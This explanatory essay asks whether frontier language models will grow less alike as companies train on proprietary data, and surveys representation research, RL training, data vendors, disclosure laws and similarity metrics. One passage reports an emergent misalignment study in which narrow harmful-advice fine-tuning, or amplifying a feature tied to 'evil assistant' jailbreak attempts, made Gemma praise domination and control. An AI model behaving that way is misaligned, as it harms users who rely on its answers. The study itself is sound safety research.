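# Will frontier AI models grow less alike as training data becomes proprietary?

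## Three kinds of likeness and the argument for divergence

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company makes one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. For years the leading companies took most of their text from the same public web. A growing share of their training material now comes from licensed archives, paid experts, records of users' activity and custom-built practice tasks. Much of this is proprietary data, meaning one company owns, licenses or generates it and does not publish it. If models resemble one another because they learned from the same material, private material might make them less alike. That would matter to researchers who hope their findings about one company's model hold for another's,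 and to anyone who uses one model to catch another's mistakes.

### Layers, training stages and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list from it, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The numbers that encode an input at a given layer are the model's representation of that input.

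Researchers can sometimes identify the pattern. Small networks that learn to add hours on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 makes 1, tend to place the numbers around a circle. Something similar happens in full-sized models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses one adding mechanism, made of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, for both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

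*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) gives the usual order of training as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Everything after pretraining is called post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps that objective but uses a much smaller set of example answers, and the model starts to behave like an assistant. In RL, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the steps of well-scored attempts more likely. The company supplies the tasks and graders, and the model's own attempts become the training material. The researcher Ilya Sutskever explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a score, and that one score is then used to train every step.

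Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and examine their internal representations. With a closed model, customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, and outsiders never see the representations. The strongest models are closed. A company that publishes a model's weights may still keep its training data private. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) wanted to trace traits of four open-weight models back to pretraining documents. They had to use a public collection of web pages as a stand-in because nobody outside the companies knows what the real documents were.

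### What it means for two models to be alike

Two models have similar representations when they arrange the same inputs in the same way. Sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, even if the two models represent each sentence with different numbers.

Dispositions are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as hedging or flattering the user, across many situations. Values are dispositions to favour some outcomes or principles over others when they conflict, such as honesty over kindness. Failure modes are recurring ways of going wrong. An equal test score is little evidence that two models share them, because two models that each get nine questions in ten right may miss the same questions or entirely different ones.

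Likeness in one respect doesn't guarantee likeness in the others. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed that two networks can share representations while computing different functions, or compute the same function from different representations. They studied two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse by hand. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities. Two such models can make almost identical predictions, each close to the best possible fit, and still have very dissimilar internal representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats similar representations as sufficient for functional similarity, but it uses "functional" to mean what someone could read out of a representation. Its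 claim is compatible with the linear-network result because two models can hold the same information and use it differently.

A harder case comes from real models. Vetter and colleagues made two copies of the same chat model. They trained one on sound advice in a single field, such as medicine, and the other on subtly harmful advice in that field, then asked each copy eight open-ended questions unrelated to the field. With Google's Gemma 3 27B and medical advice, the copy trained on sound advice gave misaligned answers, such as praise for domination and control, 0% of the time. The copy trained on harmful advice gave them 35% of the time. When narrow training changes a model's general behavior in this way, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The next question is how much the two copies, which now had opposed characters, differed internally.

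To find out, Vetter and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's numbers down into a dictionary of many thousands of features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing. Across the four models, only 7 to 27% of the features shifted. This probably understates the difference, because features of this kind fire rarely and the comparison used 44 prompts, so many of the features that didn't shift may never have fired. The method also assumes that training added nothing from scratch, since a fixed dictionary can't register such additions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to the same assumption in a related account. The steering results are better evidence. Vetter and colleagues artificially turned up a single feature in the well-behaved Gemma that normally responds to users' attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant, and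 62% of the model's answers became misaligned. Turning one feature down in a badly behaved model brought the rate close to 1%. The two characters draw largely on shared machinery, and a small change in how strongly a model uses part of it can reverse the behaviour.

The opposite case, of like answers from unlike insides, goes back to clock arithmetic. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, that is, on a clock with 59 hours. All of them saw the same training set. Most placed each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is a fixed step size. From there they went two ways. Some networks added the two angles, as a clock hand does, and gave each candidate answer *c* a score of

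cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which peaks when *c* is the right sum. Others took the midpoint of the two points and worked out which "pizza slice" of the circle's interior it fell in. Their score was

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is zero when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which belongs to no slice. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles, for which the factor is zero at different pairs of inputs. When Zhong and colleagues cut one back to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles reached 100%. The internal method therefore did affect failures, but this showed only when the network was damaged.

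McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, disputed that conclusion. They showed that Clock and Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the overlap between the sets gives the sum. Both papers seem to be right, because the networks are alike at this abstract level of description and differ at a finer one. A claim that two models "do the same thing inside" therefore means little unless it specifies the level.

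### The argument for divergence

The case for expecting models to grow apart has four premises:

1. A growing share of the data that shapes models is unshared: one company trains on it and its competitors do not.
2. The unshared data differs in kind from company to company, and not only in ownership.
3. Different data produces different representations, dispositions and failure modes.
4. No stronger force pulls the models back together.

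Laboratories may train on some of the same data even when they keep it secret. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that they outsource much of the work of building RL environments (simulated workplaces or tasks with automatic graders). A vendor can sell the same environment to several laboratories. Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why models from different companies are so similar even when their datasets may not overlap. Sutskever replied that perhaps the datasets overlap more than they seem to.

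The argument for divergence fails unless the companies' private data differ in kind. If ten companies each owned a separate collection of the same sort of writing, a model that fitted that sort of writing perfectly would be the same whichever collection it was trained on. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) makes the general point that models that perfectly fit the process behind their data would all converge. Real models fit it imperfectly. In the paper's experiments, models that differed only in their random starting point came to agree on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but on other words they could end training further apart than they began.

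That result and The Clock and the Pizza also complicate the premise about different data, because in both cases models diverged when trained on the same data. Attributing a gap between two companies' models to their data requires knowing how large a gap two runs on the same data would leave. The premise combines three claims. Vetter and colleagues' experiment strongly supports the claim about dispositions, since two small datasets produced opposed characters, but it only modestly supports the claim about representations.

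Several forces could instead make models more alike. One company can train its model on the outputs of another's, which is called distillation. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, name distillation, shared training data and common techniques as hidden links between companies' models that their analysis could not account for. Customers also want much the same things from every assistant.

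The opposing thesis, whose best-known form is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that capable models converge on one picture of the world because their data, however different, describes the same world. Even if true, this would settle only the question about representations. The essay *Varieties of Doom* accepts convergence but adds that models could agree in their description of the universe and still have different goals.

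### The version that rests on reinforcement learning

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has made the most specific version of the argument. He told Dwarkesh Patel that pretrained models are all much the same because they learn from the same data, and that differences start to appear in RL and post-training because each company devises its own methods. If he is right, models have more room to differ as training shifts towards RL.

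The shift toward RL is fairly clear, but its size is less clear. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, dates the scaling up of pretraining to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased it about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and describes a large move since then into RL on top of pretrained models. Sutskever said that companies now use more computing power for RL than for pretraining, but he cited what people say on Twitter. xAI's presentation of its Grok 4 model showed the two as about equal. The research group Epoch AI, replying to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, called the data on RL scaling thin.

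Computing power is also a poor measure of influence. As Sutskever explained in the same interview, the long attempts in RL use a great deal of computation and each yields relatively little learning, so a model that spends half its training compute on RL need not get half its character from it. The way RL works may provide a better argument for divergence. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a habit that appears early and scores well will appear in more of its later attempts, and small differences between two models can grow. However, a grader that checks a proof or runs a program rewards the same right answer in every laboratory.

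The limited direct evidence is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scored 105 models on how unusual their one-word answers were. Two releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek were built on the same pretrained model, yet one gave conformist answers and the other was among the most divergent. The difference came from later training, including a new RL recipe. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training and found that the content of their answers grew more alike. The average distance in meaning between their answers, on a scale where 0 is identical, fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after RL. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to train a model towards the one marked as better. Over the same stages,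 the models' use of headings and their ways of opening and closing an answer grew less alike. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the study hardly tests what happens when rivals train on data they keep from each other.

### Alike now, or growing more alike?

According to the divergence argument, models will become less similar over time. Evidence of how similar they are today can't confirm or refute this, because very similar models could be slowly diverging and very different ones could be converging.

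Qiu and colleagues' work shows what a measurement of level looks like. They compared answers from 18 models to the same open-ended questions and defined a score

*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_inter) / (*D*_random − *D*_intra),

where *D*_inter is the average distance between answers from different models, *D*_intra the distance between repeated answers from one model, and *D*_random the distance between answers drawn at random from all questions and models. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. For overall meaning *N* was 0.905. For the way an answer closes it was 0.101. Neither number contains any information about last year.

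Detecting a trend requires taking the same measurement on models from several dates, and such studies are new. In August 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that all earlier work on homogeneity offered only snapshots. They gave the same creative tasks to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured how much different providers' answers differed in meaning. On a task that asked for unusual uses of a common object, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a broader set of real users' requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *The One-Word Census* found a weak trend in the same direction. Within the lineages of six major providers, later releases tended to give more conformist answers (a rank correlation of −0.27).

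These results count against divergence, but they depend on what one measures. Patel and colleagues used embeddings, which compress a whole answer into one list of numbers. Qiu and colleagues also found that embedding distance shrank by 10% between 2024 and 2026 across five families of open-weight models. Yet the models diverged on 14 of the 21 text measures that changed significantly. Sentence-by-sentence distance in content grew by 9.6% and distance between closing lines by 169%, while the models' use of lists became more alike. There is some reason to trust the finer measures, since human judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing correlated better with sentence-level matching (0.606) than with whole-answer embeddings (0.417). However, Qiu and colleagues' trend rests on fifteen mostly small open-weight models, whereas Patel and colleagues' sample included dozens of closed ones.

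Neither trend isolates the effect of unshared data. Size, methods and how much each company borrowed from the others, among other things, also changed between releases, so models could grow more alike overall even while private data pushed them apart. All three studies measured what models write. Outsiders cannot measure how alike the representations inside closed models are now, let alone how that is changing.

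## How much training data is unshared

The argument that models will diverge holds only if a growing share of training data is unshared and that data differs in kind from company to company. Most of the public evidence shows only that companies keep their data secret, which doesn't establish either condition.

### Three meanings of "proprietary"

A company's training data is undisclosed if outsiders don't know what it contains, and unshared if no competitor trains on it. It differs in distribution from competitors' data if it holds different sorts of examples, or the same sorts in different proportions. Data can have one of these properties without another. For example, two companies that quietly buy the same archive share data that neither has disclosed. An exclusive deal with a publisher gives a company unshared data, even if the company discloses that data by announcing the deal.

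Unshared data can also be nearly identical in distribution. Suppose two laboratories want models that can do bookkeeping, and each buys private invoices from a different chain of dental practices. The two collections have no documents in common, but in both chains 3% of invoices contain a mistake that a careful bookkeeper would catch. If each laboratory gets 10,000 invoices, the error rates in the two samples will typically differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point, by chance. With a million invoices each, the typical difference shrinks to about a fortieth of a point. Apart from names and amounts that the models happen to memorise, little in this data would make them differ. If the second laboratory had instead bought from hospital suppliers who get 8% of their invoices wrong, the gap would stay near five points however many invoices either laboratory bought.

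In reinforcement learning, the grader is part of the data, so two laboratories can train their models differently on the same documents. For example, both could buy the same invoices, but one could reward its model for questioning every doubtful item while the other rewarded speed.

### Archives and users' activity

Outsiders can't easily tell how much licensed data is unshared. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, describes partnerships that may give the company unpublished material "such as archives and metadata", but it names no partner and doesn't state whether any licence is exclusive. Anthropic lists purchased datasets, physical texts and non-public datasets from businesses among its sources. Rivals can buy and scan the same books, but a business might sell its dataset once or several times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency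 Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders know little about licensing contracts, including their total cost. A publisher has a reason to license the same archive twice, since the second sale costs it almost nothing, so licensed data isn't necessarily unshared.

Users' activity is much harder for a rival to obtain. OpenAI states that it may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, unless they opt out. Anthropic uses conversations that users have opted to share, along with feedback and chats flagged for breaking its rules. Google may have the richest data because it owns Docs, Sheets, Drive and Maps, and SemiAnalysis points out that its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people work in them. But in January 2026, SemiAnalysis thought that Google had not yet used this data to post-train Gemini, partly because of internal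 politics.

*General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) describes how the gaming-clip platform Medal turned down a reported $500 million from OpenAI. Medal's data went instead to a spin-off, General Intuition, which trains agents on about two billion video game clips a year. That data is about as unshared as data gets, and it differs in kind from web text. Chat logs are a weaker case because, although each company holds its own exclusively by default, people probably bring many of the same spreadsheets and cover letters to every assistant.

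Owners of large platforms are also starting to keep other companies' agents out. Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool and blocked most AI agents from its site, according to Barber and Denain's survey of the market for training environments in an Epoch AI newsletter. SemiAnalysis expects Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access as far as antitrust law allows. If they do, experience of working on a platform will increasingly be limited to its owner and the companies that make deals with it.

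### Experts and practice environments

Laboratories also pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to write tasks, model answers and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an attempt. They mostly hire through intermediaries such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing. SemiAnalysis puts Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion. Scale AI, an older firm, took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024 and served all the main laboratories until Meta absorbed most of it. Several of Meta's rivals then largely stopped buying from Scale because they didn't want Meta to learn which data they wanted most.

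RL environments have the best price information of any part of the market. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and smaller, newer laboratories. Several said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, though an unusually complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

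Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that vendors charge roughly four to five times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one. The laboratory must also pay for the computing power to train on each task, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400. A task bought for $1,000 without exclusivity would therefore cost about $3,400 in total, and the exclusive version would cost $6,400 to $7,400. Exclusivity roughly doubles the total cost in this example, and a rich laboratory may well pay that for a task its rivals lack.

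It is uncertain how many labs pay for exclusive access to training environments. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 environment companies and believed that most of those it named worked under exclusive contracts, typically with one to three customers. Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and signs exclusive deals, although SemiAnalysis suspects that Anthropic wants many competing vendors so that environments become a cheap commodity. Prime Intellect, by contrast, publishes its environments for anyone to use.

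Laboratories are also making more of their training material themselves. One founder described "substantially more in-housing" to Barber and Denain, who give three motives: avoiding vendors' margins, keeping training priorities confidential, and using the laboratory's existing expertise, for instance in AI research. OpenAI is assembling its own staff of human data workers, and xAI has hired tutors directly since it launched. Even a bought environment can become a source of private data, because laboratories keep records of their models' attempts in it and use them in later training. Two companies that start from the same replica of a website will therefore end up with different derived data.

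### Why a shared vendor matters

When a vendor sells one environment to three laboratories, they share that data. Selling each laboratory exclusive tasks also poses a problem for the divergence argument, because the same staff may recruit the experts, write their instructions, check the quality and decide what a good rubric looks like. All the tasks would then reflect one firm's idea of what a competent financial analyst does, even if no task appears in two training sets. As in the bookkeeping example, the data would have a common source, in this case the vendor. This can also affect laboratories in different countries. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge also sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve their models.

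Separate vendors often copy the same product, as when two firms each build a private replica of Slack. In coding, much of the raw material is public. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, is drawn from about 450,000 proposed code changes on the public site GitHub. Filters keep the changes that make a failing test pass and that meet other criteria, which leaves 21,336 tasks. SemiAnalysis expects the leading laboratories to automate the work in a similar way, and DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for one of its models. Companies that filter the same archive in similar ways will get similar data, even if each calls its data proprietary. Private code is scarce, and SemiAnalysis believes that companies are buying defunct start-ups just to get it.

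Customers' priorities suggest the same conclusion. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth in coding and in office workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

The best case for real differences in kind comes from science. OpenAI has had a model propose changes to laboratory protocols, read the results and try again, while Anthropic has concentrated on drug trials and the paperwork for getting drugs approved. Experiments are slow and expensive, so a company can't run all of them, and SemiAnalysis argues that different choices will produce different models. But it also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will probably both end up working in both areas, in which case they could differ only in which area each entered first.

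### Companies' internal records

The newest source is the internal records of ordinary businesses. In October 2026 the training company micro1 announced that it would spend $1 billion over 12 months buying and licensing them (Constantin, *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, 2026). It wants operating procedures, customer databases, project histories and records of how teams reach decisions, and it builds RL environments from them. It pays a qualifying company more than $100,000, rising to more than $500,000 for a large dataset or work across several teams and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. At those rates the money would cover fewer than 10,000 companies. A month before the announcement, micro1 had entered a competing bid for the records of Spirit Airlines.

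These records are private and contain things that rarely reach the web, such as how a firm handles an exception to its own rules, but they may not be exclusive to one AI company. Sellers keep ownership of the underlying data, so they could license it again unless a contract forbids it. micro1, like Surge, also supplies companies that train frontier models. It strips out personal information where relevant and may rewrite some datasets synthetically, which could remove part of what made a particular firm's records distinctive. It further narrows the range by prioritizing material in English, first from the United States and then from other Western markets.

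An AI lab that bought an airline's complete records and kept them to itself would have data that is both unshared and unusual. But most small and medium-sized firms resemble others in their trade. If a thousand of these firms each sold its records to one of several labs, every lab might still get a representative sample of the same office work.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders could test much of this if companies named their data sources, but companies increasingly don't. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 items of information they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues found that training data was among the most opaque topics. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency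 Index*, 2025).

The fall in the average score overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only 9 unchanged and tightened several others. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Some of the decline is still real, because certain companies stopped publishing information they had published before. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%.

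Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable openly downloadable releases and found that none came with the full data recipe. All of this evidence is about undisclosed data, which isn't necessarily unshared. A company that scored zero on the Index could be training on exactly the same data as its rivals.

Two laws now require some disclosure. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content using a standard template. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*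 (Mätzler).

The template is deliberately coarse. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail it requires varies by type of source to protect trade secrets. For text, a provider picks one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It also states whether it used public datasets, licensed data, other private datasets, its own web crawling, user data and synthetic data. No central registry collects the completed templates, so Maynard, in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, assembled a dataset from archived copies. Maynard found that Google for Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI for GPT-5.5, xAI for Grok 4.5 and Meta for Muse Spark all reported the top size range for text, images, audio and video.

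In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It confirms that it obtained private datasets from third parties but describes them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". If a rival also reports obtaining private datasets, the two companies might have bought the same files from the same broker or entirely different ones. The disclosure rules therefore reveal more about the data companies share than the data they don't, because providers have to list large public datasets but can leave private ones unnamed unless their existence is already public. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, providers are also supposed to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by volume, which would let readers compare companies' web data. But in that part of its summary, OpenAI describes only kinds of site, such as patent repositories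 and government resources, without naming any.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers 12 topics. On paper, it goes further than the European template by requiring developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether they bought or licensed them. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found that OpenAI and xAI had answered with broad groups, such as public material and data from partners. It is not yet settled how much detail the law's required "high-level summary" must include.

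xAI is challenging the law in court. It calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words that Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes from the complaint. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case went on. An appeals court heard the company's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the duty to disclose stands for now.

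xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a disclosure rule detailed enough to let outsiders measure the overlap in companies' training data would also tend to increase that overlap. A regulator could avoid this by comparing companies' vendor lists and contract terms in confidence. Neither set of public summaries comes close to providing such a comparison.

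### Why token share is a poor measure

Even if companies published exact token counts, private data would probably look trivial beside the web, which could be badly misleading. The following figures are invented for illustration.

A hypothetical laboratory pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens of public text. It then buys a million private tasks, each with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, for $1,000 apiece. The total is $1 billion, about the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed. During RL, the model attempts every task 150 times and writes 100,000 tokens per attempt. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so each token of an attempt takes about 8 operations per parameter.

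| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | 20 trillion tokens, public | 10 billion tokens, private |
| Tokens processed | 20 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Operations per parameter | 6 × 20 trillion = 120 trillion | 8 × 15 trillion = 120 trillion |

Private data makes up 0.05% of the tokens that the laboratory collected, but training on it uses half of the training compute. If the laboratory also counted the model's own attempts as data, it could accurately report that 43% of the data stems from private tasks.

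Half is towards the high end of what companies seem to do. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it, and put the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5%. Google has since increased its post-training compute. What a stage of training changes in the finished model is a better guide to its influence than either count, since compute is an imperfect measure too. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its progress came from post-training alone.

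## Do capable models converge on the same representations?

Models trained on very different data might still learn the same representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and better models recover more of the objects.

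### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why capable models' representations would converge: training on many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity. These reasons depend on shared data to different degrees.

A representation that only has to separate cats from dogs can take many forms, but fewer of those forms also support counting the animals, naming their breeds and describing what they are doing. Models trained on more tasks should therefore have fewer ways to differ, and predicting the next word of web text amounts to a great many tasks at once. This argument applies even if two laboratories share no training documents, as long as they train for overlapping abilities, and the demand for coding and office environments suggests that they do. The argument is weaker if laboratories specialise, because two models that each master a different thousand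 tasks may still use different representations. Huh and colleagues concede that special-purpose systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

Greater capacity is a less reliable cause of convergence, because the best representation depends on the data as well as the training objective. The argument for convergence is that if one representation is the best possible for an objective, large models are more likely to reach it, while small models will each miss it in their own way. But in the bookkeeping example, larger models would fit each laboratory's error rate more exactly, and the gap between the two rates would remain. Extra capacity therefore removes differences that come from poor fit but not those that come from the data. If private collections differ in kind, larger models might even represent the difference more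 accurately.

The simplicity argument for convergence is that, of the many representations that can fit the same data, deep networks tend to learn simple ones. Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with model size. Because it comes from the networks and the training method, it would remain even if developers stopped sharing data. But the bias only favors simple representations among those that fit the data, and the simplest fit to hospital records may not resemble the simplest fit to court filings.

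Convergence may also require laboratories to train in similar ways. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it using only matrix multiplication. Many versions of this network reconstruct the input equally well but differ in how far apart they place the inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs of training runs agreed on those distances at any finite sample size. When both runs in a pair used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. The effect was less clear in image networks, where runs without weight decay also came to agree on which inputs were neighbours.

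Huh and colleagues support their three reasons with a proof for an idealised world of discrete events. They consider a learner that has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The similarity it learns for observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ],

which is large when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. If pictures and sentences each record every event in a one-to-one way, these probabilities are the same for both, so an image learner and a text learner arrive at the same similarities. Colours offer a real example. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout of colours from how often they occur together in images as from language models, and both resembled human perception.

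The proof assumes that both learners observe the same events at the same rates. Two companies that sampled the same kind of office work would nearly meet that condition, but a company that trained on airline records and one that trained on drug trials would not, at least for the part of their data that differs.

### Two ways to score similarity

To test whether models converge, researchers need a score that ignores the arbitrary numbering inside each model. They run the same *n* inputs through both models and write each model's representations as a table with one row per input and one column per number. The number of columns is the representation's width, *d*. After subtracting each column's average, call the tables *X* and *Y*. The first score, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

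CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

Each entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* is the sum, over all inputs, of the products of one column of *X* and one column of *Y*, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if rotating and uniformly rescaling one representation turns it into the other, and 0 if no column of *X* correlates with any column of *Y*.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at who is close to whom. For each input *i*, let *N*_A(*i*) be its *k* closest neighbours in model A and *N*_B(*i*) its *k* closest in model B. The score is the average over all inputs of

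|*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*,

the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. How far away the neighbours are makes no difference.

A made-up case shows how differently the two scores can behave. Suppose that each model represents six words by a single number.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 3 |
| horse | 3 | 1 |
| car | 10 | 10 |
| bus | 11 | 13 |
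| train | 13 | 11 |

With one column per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the columns, which is 0.90. With *k* = 1, the nearest-neighbour score is 0, because every word has a different nearest neighbour in each model. For example, the closest word to "cat" is "dog" in model A and "horse" in model B. With *k* = 2, the score is 1, because in both models each animal's neighbours are the other two animals, and likewise for vehicles. The models share the same broad categories but differ in all the finer detail, so they look identical, very similar or unrelated depending on the score.

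### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by performance on a standard collection of visual tasks and computed the average nearest-neighbour score within each group. Models in the better-performing groups had more similar representations than models in the weaker groups.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares vision models with language models. The vision models were given images from Wikipedia, and the language models were given the captions. The paper then checked whether images that a vision model represented as similar had captions that a language model also represented as similar. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with a language model's ability to predict text. Vision models trained on images paired with text (the CLIP family) agreed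 with language models most, but less so after further training to classify images. This drop is relevant to post-training because narrower training made a broad model less like other models.

The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also conceded that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Captions can't fully convey a solar eclipse, for example, and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a picture. More detailed captions did raise the scores. They had not yet seen the same convergence in robotics. They added that researchers' shared goals and hardware could make models alike for reasons largely unrelated to reality. Those pressures would continue even if companies shared no data.

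### What unrelated models would score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores like these need a baseline. Representations with nothing in common don't generally score zero on CKA, and their score depends on the size of the models.

Width is one cause. Suppose that *X* and *Y* contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in *n* rows and *d* columns. Each entry of *X*ᵀ*Y* is a sum of *n* random products, so its average is 0 but its average square is *n*. There are *d*² entries, so ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² is about *nd*². In *X*ᵀ*X*, each of the *d* diagonal entries is a sum of *n* squares. It comes to about *n*, and its square to about *n*². The other entries, roughly *d*² of them, have an average square of *n* each. Together they make ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² about *dn*² + *d*²*n*, or *nd*(*n* + *d*), and the same holds for *Y*. Dividing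 gives

CKA by chance ≈ *nd*² / [*nd*(*n* + *d*)] = *d* / (*n* + *d*).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations of width 1,024 have a CKA score of about 0.5, and two of width 4,096 score about 0.8. CKA would therefore rise as wider models were compared on the same inputs, even if the models had nothing in common.

Real representations vary mainly along fewer directions than they have columns, which lowers the baseline. Shi and colleagues give the exact baseline for any two representations as the geometric mean of their effective dimensions, divided by *n* − 1. The effective dimension counts the directions along which a representation varies, giving more weight to those with more variation. For the random tables above, it is about *nd*/(*n* + *d*), so the formula gives the same result as before.

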